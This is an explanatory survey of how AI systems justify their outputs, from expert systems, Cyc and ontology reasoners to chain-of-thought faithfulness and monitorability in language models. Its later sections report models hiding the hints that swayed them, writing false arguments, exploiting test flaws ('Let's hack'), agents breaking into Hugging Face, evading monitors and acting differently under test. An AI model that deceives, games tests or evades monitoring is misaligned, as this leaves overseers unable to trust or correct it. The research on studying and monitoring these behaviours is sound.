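Swartout assumed that people would trust a program more if it could justify its advice. Ye and Johnson (1995) observed in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was little evidence that explanations influenced users at all. In their laboratory study, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three types of explanation: a trace, a justification (meaning a rationale) and a strategy.

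Suppose, for example, that such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little for unpaid bills. A trace would list the 30% rise in credit sales, the unchanged reserve, and the rule that connects these facts to the conclusion. A rationale would add that when a company sells more on credit, more of its customers are likely to default. A strategy would show that the system examines reserves early because they depend heavily on management's judgment.

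Ye and Johnson measured how much the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and rationales changed attitudes the most. This supports Swartout's view that people want to know why a rule is sound, and suggests he was right to focus on that. However, the sample was small, and the auditors did not use a working system. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, listed the reliance on simulated systems as a limitation of the earlier research. They also noted that people with different levels of expertise choose different explanations, so the type that persuades experienced auditors may not be the one a trainee would look for.

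A bigger difficulty is that acceptance is a poor measure of quality. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply in fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, an auditor who accepts a wrong conclusion may not find out for years. An explanation that made people more willing to accept every conclusion, sound or unsound, would have scored well in this experiment.

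In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were correct or not. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

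These two studies show that the auditing experiment would have needed to include some wrong conclusions and count how often each type of explanation helped people reject them. The studies did not compare traces, rationales and strategies, however, and a language model's explanation doesn't come from a stored refinement structure.

A rationale might do well in such a test. A cardiologist who reads only that the program multiplied the dose by 0.67 for myxedema has little to object to, but one who reads that myxedema increases the heart's automaticity can recognise a false claim. Someone who knows less about the thyroid might find the same sentence reassuring. Researchers could measure both effects by planting a false link in XPLAIN's domain model and asking physicians of varying experience to approve or reject the resulting doses.

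## Cyc and ontology reasoners: justification records in very large knowledge bases

Cyc has tens of millions of statements, whereas MYCIN ran on several hundred rules, few enough for one person to read them all. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in July 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to give computers the common sense that expert systems lacked, and his company, Cycorp, has developed it since 1995. Two of the examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) are that people have to be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. By 1995, a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. *The Cyc System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004) reports more than 155,000 concepts and 2.5 million facts and rules, and *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (Cycorp, 2021) reports about 1.5 million concepts and over 25 million facts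 and rules.

### Assertions with a source and a context

An assertion in Cyc consists mainly of a sentence in a formal language called CycL, a truth value, and the context in which the sentence has that value. Cyc also stores the reasons for each assertion, and Cycorp's *Glossary* distinguishes two kinds. An asserted argument records which user or application entered the statement and when. A deduction lists the assertions that Cyc derived it from, like a justification in Doyle's system. A user who keeps asking why will eventually reach entries recording that a certain source told Cyc that something was true in a certain context at a certain time, which are Cyc's equivalent of Weyhrauch's "the teacher told me".

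The contexts, called microtheories, group assertions that share background assumptions. One microtheory contains "fluorine is a gas" and specifies once, for all its assertions, that temperature and pressure are in the usual range for the Earth's surface. Assertions have to be consistent only within a microtheory, so Cyc can name several Jedi in its Star Wars microtheory and deny that any exist in the real world. Two experts who disagree can each have a microtheory, and Cyc can report what either would advise and why.

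This keeps each assertion short, but someone who reads "fluorine is a gas" in an explanation has to look up the microtheory to find the assumption about temperature. The record does point to the microtheory, whereas FOL's dependency numbers did not point to FOL's declarations.

### Arguments on both sides

Most of Cyc's rules are true by default but have exceptions, so Cyc can often find arguments both for and against the same statement. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Suppose Cyc has rules that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home and that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc collects both arguments, along with a weaker one that Fred probably doesn't speak Basque because few people do. It then applies higher-level rules for ranking arguments, prefers the more specific one, and concludes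 that Fred speaks Basque. If strong arguments remain on both sides and Cyc cannot rank them, it accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

In Doyle's system, a programmer would have had to put "lives in Vitoria" in the outlist of the assumption that Fred speaks Spanish. Cyc instead prefers the more specific argument, a rule that covers both Basque speakers and penguins. Cyc can also show the user the arguments it rejected. A user who saw only the argument from Vitoria would not know whether Cyc had considered Fred's nationality.

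Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home. If someone had entered the example's rule as a fact, a reader who knew the city could follow the record to the false assertion and find out who had entered it, but a reader who didn't know the city would see a sensible ranking of two plausible arguments.

### What the user sees

Cyc uses templates to translate its reasoning into English. Lenat and Marcus describe the resulting paragraphs as "somewhat stilted but readable". The explanation includes the sources of the facts Cyc used. If Cyc cannot deduce an answer, it can fill the gaps with plausible guesses, and the user can confirm or reject each guess in the explanation.

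One of Lenat and Marcus's examples concerns a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc assumes that they are not and derives a contradiction. The explanation that a user would read runs roughly as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. People who see an event know who did what.
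4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy.

The argument uses six rules of thumb, each reasonable but none true in every case. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only 74% of the time. With a hundred rules that each held 99% of the time, the figure would be 37%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the argument would no longer be much evidence for it. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong in this way, and they report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments. A reader could therefore find every step reasonable and still be too confident in the conclusion.

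Few people would read a justification a hundred lines long. Cycorp describes a system that selects a few key steps for each user and lets them ask for more detail about any of them. Some selection is necessary because Cycorp estimates that over 95% of the knowledge behind a typical answer was acquired years earlier for other purposes. For example, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic might ask for patients who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017. Cyc works out that "and" must mean "or" by using the rule that the same body part can't be removed twice. The derivation depends on this rule, but a physician doesn't need to read it, just as a voter doesn't need to read the ballots in Doyle's election example.

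Doyle left it to the programmer to mark such details, while Cyc is designed to identify them automatically. This would be an advance if it worked well, since Chari and colleagues found that expert systems' trace-based explanations typically ignored the user's context. But Cycorp's overview doesn't report any test of whether Cyc selects the steps users need.

Some of the steps may not exist as separate records. Cyc computes in advance which places contain which, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through dozens of statements. A specialised reasoner does this, one of more than 1,100, each with its own way of storing knowledge. Lenat writes in a footnote that the team had turned off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier, because more than a million queries in a row had timed out on reaching it.

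Cycorp's glossary defines "HL support" as an entry that stands in for justifications that are impractical or impossible to write out, and one entry can represent thousands or even millions of them. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus's claim that Cyc produces a complete step-by-step trace of every argument. It makes little difference in the Austin example, because Cyc can reconstruct a chain of places from the statements behind the table. The chain would support the answer without being how Cyc found it, like the proofs that Weyhrauch wanted to produce on request.

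When a query fails, Cyc has no proof to show, but trained users can open an inference browser that lists the rules Cyc used and the microtheories it could access. Researchers also built a debugging tool for a version of Cyc with more than a million facts. The tool generated a small set of partial proofs to suggest what knowledge was missing, which gave users at least a partial explanation of why the query failed.

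### Lenat and Marcus on language models

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that an AI system would need before people could trust it where errors have serious consequences, beginning with explanation. If someone keeps asking why, the answers should become more basic until they reach first principles or given facts, and every fact and rule should have a known source. They argue that language models cannot do this. In one example, a physician asked ChatGPT for a reference, and it cited a nonexistent article, attributing it to a real journal and to people who had published there. They conclude that such models are unsuitable for medical decisions and other uses that require an audit, and that Cyc could supply the missing justifications.

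Their examples of errors come from the chatbots of early 2023 and are already dated. One is ChatGPT's answer that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. The argument about sources is less dated because it doesn't depend on how often a model is wrong. A model can produce a correct answer without any stored link from the answer to the texts it learned the facts from. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages, but a citation alone doesn't establish that the answer came from that page.

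The case for Cyc as the remedy is weaker. Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it handles English less well than chatbots do, and that it is often too slow. They therefore propose combining Cyc with a language model, so that Cyc checks the model's claims and the model translates English into CycL. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation described the date as touching the object, though it looked almost right at first. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such mistakes, but if it missed one, the user would get a valid justification for the answer to a different question.

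Lenat and Marcus's most persuasive example is a project that Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic carried out for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical analysis had linked genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the correlations were noise. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as ten or so steps from a mutation, through a protein and a chemical reaction, to early osteoporosis. The long justifications were useful because people could test the intermediate steps. These often led to further predictions, such as slightly raised vitamin D in the same patient, which researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus do not say how many of the chains passed.

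### Cost and outside evaluation

By 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work, and Cycorp puts the cost at a quarter of a billion dollars. Staff check each axiom by hand and try to make it as general as possible, so that "different horses don't share a leg" becomes a rule about physical objects and their parts. Larger teams got less done in total. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called the project a catastrophic failure in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, because it needed an endless supply of knowledge and could not learn on its own. Cycorp replies that reuse makes the work worthwhile, and that over 99% of the knowledge a new application needs is typically already in place.

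Outsiders have had little chance to check such figures. Cycorp says that more than half of the world's 15 largest companies have relied on Cyc, but it does not name them or publish results from their use of it. The inference engine's code is proprietary, and in 2017 Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc, a free version with a small part of the knowledge base. Ernest Davis and Marcus noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. The claims for its explanations therefore rest mostly on examples selected by the people who built it.

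Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. Cycorp still offers Cyc to businesses. In August 2026, Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the size of the knowledge base as about 25 million assertions, roughly the same as in 2021, so either its growth has slowed or the page is out of date.

### Justifications in ontologies

Ontology researchers took a more open approach, with a public standard and many competing reasoners. An ontology is a set of axioms that define the terms of a subject and relate them to each other. The standard language for writing ontologies is the Web Ontology Language, OWL. Some medical ontologies define hundreds of thousands of terms. A reasoner is a program that works out what follows from the axioms, for example that one class is contained in another or that a class cannot have any members.

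In this field, a justification is a set of axioms instead of a stored link. If O is the ontology and c is a conclusion, a justification is a subset J of O from which c follows, such that c does not follow from any smaller subset of J. This is much like one of the minimal assumption sets in de Kleer's labels, except that every axiom counts as an assumption. Take four axioms:

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
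| 1 | Every heart surgeon is a surgeon |
| 2 | Every surgeon is a doctor |
| 3 | Every surgeon holds a surgical licence |
| 4 | Anyone who holds a surgical licence is a doctor |

The axioms entail that every heart surgeon is a doctor, and this conclusion has two justifications, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. The larger one is still minimal, since removing any of its three axioms breaks the argument. The full set of four is not a justification, because the conclusion still follows without axiom 2. Anyone who thinks the conclusion is wrong can see that deleting axiom 1 would remove it, but deleting only axiom 2 would not.

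### Finding one justification, then all of them

The simplest method needs no record of how the reasoner works. A program removes one axiom at a time and runs the reasoner on the rest. If the conclusion still follows, the program discards the axiom, and otherwise puts it back:

| Axiom removed | Axioms left | Does the conclusion follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | no | put 1 back |
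| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | yes | discard 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | no | put 3 back |
| 4 | 1, 3 | no | put 4 back |

This leaves {1, 3, 4}. If the program had started from axiom 4 and worked backwards, it would have found {1, 2}. The order determines which justification a user sees first, as it did in Doyle's system. Testing thousands of axioms one by one would be slow, so practical tools usually begin with axioms that share terms with the conclusion, add others until the conclusion follows, and then remove the ones that aren't needed. Some reasoners can also keep track of the axioms they use, which narrows the search.

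To find the rest, Kalyanpur, Parsia and colleagues adapted a method in 2007 that Raymond Reiter had developed for diagnosing faulty devices. The program deletes one axiom from a known justification and looks for another in what remains:

- Without axiom 1, the conclusion no longer follows, so this branch ends.
- Without axiom 3, the program finds {1, 2}. Deleting either of these as well removes the conclusion.
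- Without axiom 4, {1, 2} is again available, and the branch ends in the same way.

Every branch has ended, so there are only two justifications. The search cannot miss one. No justification contains another, so a missed justification would lack at least one axiom from each one found. On the branch that deletes those axioms, the missed justification would remain intact, so the conclusion would still follow and the branch could not have ended.

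The number of justifications can grow exponentially. Suppose an argument has ten stages, and each stage can be reached from the one before by two routes, with two axioms on each route. That makes 40 axioms and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications. With 20 stages, there are 80 axioms and more than a million justifications. The full list is too long for any program to produce quickly or for anyone to read.

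A justification found by deleting axioms does not record what the reasoner did. The reasoner may have reached "every heart surgeon is a doctor" through the surgical licence, even though the tool displays {1, 2}. The difference hardly matters to someone repairing the ontology, who needs to know which axioms are responsible for the conclusion.

### Can people follow a minimal set?

Removing every irrelevant axiom might seem enough to make a justification readable. An example from Matthew Horridge and his colleagues at Manchester, slightly simplified here, suggests otherwise:

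1. No person is a film.
2. Something is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
3. Everything R-rated is a film.
4. Anything with a violence level is a film.

These four axioms imply that there are no people. Something with no violence level counts as having only high ones, since it has none that are not high. It is therefore R-rated, which makes it a film. Anything that does have a violence level is a film by axiom 4. So everything is a film, and because no person is a film, nothing can be a person. All four axioms are necessary, but the list omits the intermediate conclusion that everything is a film, which the reader needs to understand the argument.

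Horridge, Bail and colleagues (2011), in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications*, tested how well people understood such sets of axioms. They devised a score to predict a justification's difficulty from features such as the variety of its axioms and whether it implied, without stating, that everything belonged to one class. They then chose justifications with low and high scores from a large collection they had extracted from real ontologies. A small group of volunteers from a master's course on ontology engineering were each shown sets of axioms, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The main measure was the proportion of wrong answers.

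In most comparisons, participants made significantly more mistakes on the justifications scored as hard. Where there was no clear difference, follow-up sessions suggested that the difficulty came from parts of axioms that played no role in the argument, such as the thriller script in axiom 2.

The participants had studied the language, so people without training would presumably do worse. The method may also overestimate how much they understood, because someone can answer "yes" by guessing or for the wrong reason. The experiment is good evidence that minimal justifications vary greatly in difficulty, and that even people who know the notation can fail to understand a short one. It is too small to show how common such cases are for working ontology engineers.

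Horridge and his colleagues proposed two remedies. One was to trim each axiom to the part the argument uses, which in the film example would remove the thriller script. The other was to add intermediate conclusions, such as "everything is a film". Both make the explanation less like the stored ontology, which contains neither the trimmed axiom nor the added conclusion. Nguyen (2013), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations For Entailments In Ontologies*, worked on explaining such conclusions in ordinary language. Readers then don't have to know the notation, but they would still need the missing step about films.

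### Exploring a record by removing parts of it

Software can also let people test parts of a large record without reading all of it. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to intelligence reports assembled by several people and programs. Its software computes minimal supporting sets like de Kleer's and lets the analyst switch off a source, a person or a type of operation to see which conclusions remain.

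In a fictional example, three derivations support the conclusion that a cargo ship called the *Lady Ada* was in the United States. One uses signals from the ship's transponder, another a shipping news report and the third a Twitter post. An analyst who suspects that the crew falsified the signals can switch off all data reported by the ship itself, and the other two derivations still support the conclusion. If the analyst also switches off the program that recognises names in text, the conclusion disappears. The software can also show how one person's low confidence in a document affects everything derived from it.

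This lets the analyst find out, without reading the whole derivation, what would change if an input were withdrawn. Friedman and colleagues write that complete derivation trees often contain too much to assess. They add that their own diagrams are not necessarily explanations, although a program could use them to produce some. They had not yet tested the software with users, and they expected very large systems to need further filtering. They also had to assume that every program logs its sources completely and correctly, as Doyle assumed of his problem solvers.

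## Language models that write out their reasoning

Friedman and colleagues had to assume that every program logged its sources. A large language model has no such log. It is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, and what it has learned is spread over billions of numbers rather than stored as statements and rules that a person can read. But since 2022 researchers have had models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought.

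### Text that the model reads back

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each by processing the question and everything it has written so far. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Jason Wei and colleagues with introducing chain-of-thought prompting, which greatly improved models' results on complex problems by getting them to write intermediate steps before answering. Newer systems, known as reasoning models, write these steps without being prompted to. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training adjusts its network to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

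Take the circuit from EL's analysis, where a 4 kilohm resistor with 8 V across it shares a loop with a 1 kilohm resistor and a source. A model might write:

1. The current through R1 is 8 V divided by 4 kilohms, which is 2 mA.
2. R2 is in the same loop, so it also carries 2 mA.
3. The voltage across R2 is therefore 2 V.
4. So the source supplies 10 V.

This looks like the last four lines of EL's database with the reasons put into words, but the model's sentences lack EL's stored links. If someone withdrew the resistance of R2, EL followed those links and withdrew the 10 V too. When the network produced "10", it could have drawn on the three steps, the question, similar problems from its training, or a remark by the user that the answer was probably 10, and the text might look the same in every case.

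EL's records could be incomplete too, but the program acted on them, so a mistake in a record could show up in the program's behaviour. A sentence in a chain of thought also influences later text, but nobody has specified how much. Researchers tracing a network's internal computation have found a model whose explanation of how it added numbers did not match how it had actually added them.

### Editing the reasoning

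Researchers usually test faithfulness by examining a model's behavior, because its internal mechanisms are hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists some of the signs they look for, such as reasoning steps that contradict the final answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four of their tests, which would look like this for the circuit:

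| Test | Applied to the circuit | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer early | Ask for the voltage before the model writes any steps | If the answer is the same, the model may not need the steps |
| Add a mistake | Change the current in step 2 from 2 mA to 3 mA | If the answer becomes 11 V, the model is using that step |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps without changing their meaning | If the answer changes, the exact wording mattered |
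| Use filler | Replace the steps with meaningless tokens | If the answer is the same, the content of the steps was unnecessary |

The test with a mistake is the closest to changing a premise in EL's database. Its result can be ambiguous. If the model still answers 10 V, it may not have used step 2, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. The benefit of writing out the steps did not seem to come only from the extra computation or the phrasing, so the content probably mattered. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. One plausible explanation is that more capable models can solve the same problems without the steps, which then become a commentary on the answer.

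### Hints that go unmentioned

Another kind of test changes the question instead of the reasoning. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to their prompts, such as suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. These features influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Those experiments came before reasoning models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) ran a similar test on three reasoning models, using exam questions with a cue in the prompt. The reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models such as GPT-4o. Chua and Evans cautioned that the tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

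Even so, reasoning models leave out a great deal. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two of them exam questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

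In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected to judging whether an explanation is faithful by whether it mentions the hint. If a hint points to option C, a model might write an argument about the strengths of C without mentioning the hint. The hint shaped the argument, and the argument may have produced the answer. The text would fail Anthropic's test, but it could pass a test like Lanham's if editing the argument changed the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures classified as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint.

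The 25% figure means that a reader would often have missed a reason to doubt the answer, not that three quarters of the reasoning was fake. The records of Doyle's meeting program similarly left out the earlier booking.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into the text

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue that harder tasks are different because of how the networks work:

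1. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers.
2. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including results for earlier tokens. It cannot use results from the layers above.
3. The only way to get a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom is to write a token, which the network then reads as input.
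4. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the written text.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and each step of a calculation needs at least one layer. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes through the network, so the model has to write something down at least nine times. Korbak and colleagues compare this text to working memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites supporting evidence from earlier experiments, in which the chain of thought became a necessary part of the computation once the task was hard enough.

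The argument shows that the text must carry information, but not that people can understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think this unlikely by default, because models first learn language from human writing and tend to use it as people do. They also admit that a model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and leave out the rest.

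Another reason to expect the text to be informative is that developers of reasoning models can reward only the final result during training, which puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. As a result, models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The text has also helped investigators. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes him as writing that a lack of chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hampered the investigation. The transcripts were raw material for explanations, which is what Doyle had promised in 1977.

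Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, and developers could start rewarding reasoning for how it looks. New architectures could pass intermediate results along as numbers instead of text. Some harmful actions may also need too little reasoning for the argument to apply.

### Measuring what a reader can learn

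A chain of thought can omit a great deal and still be useful to someone checking for a particular problem. Researchers call this monitorability, meaning how well a reader can identify particular aspects of what a model did. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. OpenAI uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, which come in three kinds:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
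- **Process:** The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** The researchers can measure some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The basic score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

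OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, examined how well models can control their reasoning when instructed to. A typical instruction was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The result is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to disguise it.

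Six months later the picture was worse. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's monitorability had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the fall to shorter and less informative reasoning, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Astra could also control its reasoning much better. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. (Short texts are easier to control, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.3% from March.)

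In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In this test, the final answer was sometimes a better guide to the opinion's influence than the reasoning before it.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when instructed to. But it saw no evidence that the model could hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument. But a more capable model needs to write less for the same task, so fewer tasks require much written reasoning. OpenAI ran these tests itself and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, which may have been better at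 interpreting its own style of reasoning than Astra's.

Later reports reach similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It found that networks better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase control over the reasoning. The March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect probably depends on how developers do the training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests.

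Control over the reasoning doesn't reliably predict monitorability, though. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the instructions and monitoring tests used. A new design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor, either. DiffusionGemma has shorter chains of thought than the corresponding Gemma model, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found the two models about equally monitorable.

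Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked logs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. This result needs repeating because OpenAI has not published the number of logs or an explanation, and especially because monitors in OpenAI's own tests did substantially better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. But it resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people rely more on answers, even wrong ones.

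Another problem is that models may behave differently in tests. Exame reports that in one evaluation, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding sessions.

In December, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed training models to write more informative reasoning. Their method rewards a chain of thought C for its mutual information with the output Y:

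I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is the entropy that de Kleer and Williams used to measure uncertainty about a diagnosis, so the formula measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about the output. It was tried on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability reportedly improved in all three. The measure still differs from faithfulness. If a model wrote "I will choose C" and then chose C, the text would greatly reduce uncertainty about the output without revealing the hint that led to it.

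### A ledger of claims around the model

Another approach is to record what supports a model's claims, without relying on the model's account of its own thinking. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models search the literature, run experiments and draft papers. An ordinary program keeps a ledger of the claims, the evidence for them, the experimental runs that produced it, and the sentences in the draft that rely on each claim. If someone corrects a mistake in the data or code, the ledger shows which claims and sentences have lost their support.

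The ledger gives each claim one or more sets of evidence, any of which is sufficient. It can also list required premises and other dependencies, such as the version of a program. A piece of evidence is "live" if nobody has rejected or replaced it and everything it was derived from is live too. A claim is live if all the evidence in at least one of its sets is live, along with all its premises and dependencies. Take a claim with the sets {E1, E2} and {E3}, a required premise P and a dependency Q:

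| What someone withdraws | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| E1 | It stays live, because E3 is enough |
| E1 and E3 | It is no longer live, because E2 is not enough alone |
| P | It is no longer live, although both sets are intact |
| Q | It is no longer live, although Q never counted as evidence |

A simpler ledger might link each piece of evidence to the claim separately. It could not record that the claim needs both E1 and E2, so it would keep the claim as long as either remained. In a small trial with ten revisions, the sets identified exactly what was affected in all ten cases, and separate links did so in six. A third scheme, which withdrew everything that depended on the changed item, was right in only four because it also removed claims that had other support. The developers had written the dependencies for this trial themselves.

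Kumar and colleagues don't claim to have invented this logic. They map it onto both Doyle's and de Kleer's systems:

| In the ledger | In Doyle's system | In de Kleer's system |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient set of evidence | The inlist of one justification | One environment |
| All the sufficient sets for a claim | The claim's justifications | The claim's label |
| A required premise | A member of every inlist | A member of every environment |
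| A live claim | A node that is in | A fact with an environment whose assumptions all currently hold |
| Rejected evidence | A retracted assumption | An assumption removed from the current set |

They checked the match by writing a small version of each older system and running both on 3,600 simulated revisions. Both gave the reference answer every time, while the ledger gave it 3,551 times. The 49 differences came from details of the ledger's implementation, such as how it handles two links between the same evidence and the same claim.

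The ledger differs from the early systems in how it handles conflicts and defaults. It has no outlists, so it cannot accept a claim by default and drop it when something counts against it, as Doyle's system could with "Tweety flies". It has no nogoods and does not backtrack. If live evidence counts against a live claim, it marks the claim as contested and leaves the decision to someone else. It also holds only one state at a time, so it cannot compare alternatives side by side as de Kleer's system could.

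It adds protection against half-finished changes. The program applies each revision to a private copy, checks the result against a list of rules, and saves either the whole revision or none of it. A language model can propose a change but cannot override a failed check, and the program won't release a draft if any sentence relies on a claim without current support.

Gärdenfors's worry about how much work it takes to track sources looks less serious here. In a ledger with 300,000 records, a revision took about 65 seconds, of which only 0.2 seconds went to following the dependencies. Most of the rest was spent copying, checking and saving the whole ledger, and a better storage design could reduce that time.

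### Missing links

All of this depends on someone registering the right links. In one simulation, Kumar and colleagues left out 40% of the links between claims and their true evidence, then withdrew that evidence. About 41% of the claims wrongly stayed live, and the ledger reported no errors.

Small omissions can cause disproportionately many errors. When the researchers removed 5% of the links at random, 17.2% of the draft sentences that should have lost support kept it. A claim may need several pieces of evidence, and one missing link is enough to let it keep support it should lose. False links can also make a claim appear to have alternative support. With 10% false links and none missing, 23.4% of the unsupported sentences were still treated as supported.

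Kumar and colleagues also tested the ledger on 13 real corrections to scientific software, one of which changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206. In every case the claim lost its support when they replaced the old output, and regained it when they attached and verified the new one. This shows that the bookkeeping works, but the developers had supplied the links. The ledger checks that files are unaltered, that a run succeeded and, if someone supplies a suitable test, that the result can be reproduced. It does not check whether a new number supports the old claim, and a claim marked "verified" may still rest on a badly designed experiment. Nobody outside the project had yet used the ledger, and a planned study with independent annotators had not taken place.

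The ledger also contains little information about the model that wrote the claims. Suppose a model drafts a claim because it resembles sentences in papers from its training data, then runs an experiment that happens to support the claim. The entry would be the same as if the model had drawn the claim from the experiment. If the model ran ten experiments and registered only the two favourable ones as evidence, the support for the claim would look just as good.

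Choices about what to investigate are even harder to explain from the ledger. The ledger requires every decision to cite evidence or give a reason, and it can withdraw a decision's support when the evidence fails. But a reason the model writes may be no more faithful than its chain of thought.

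## Tracing dependencies inside a neural network

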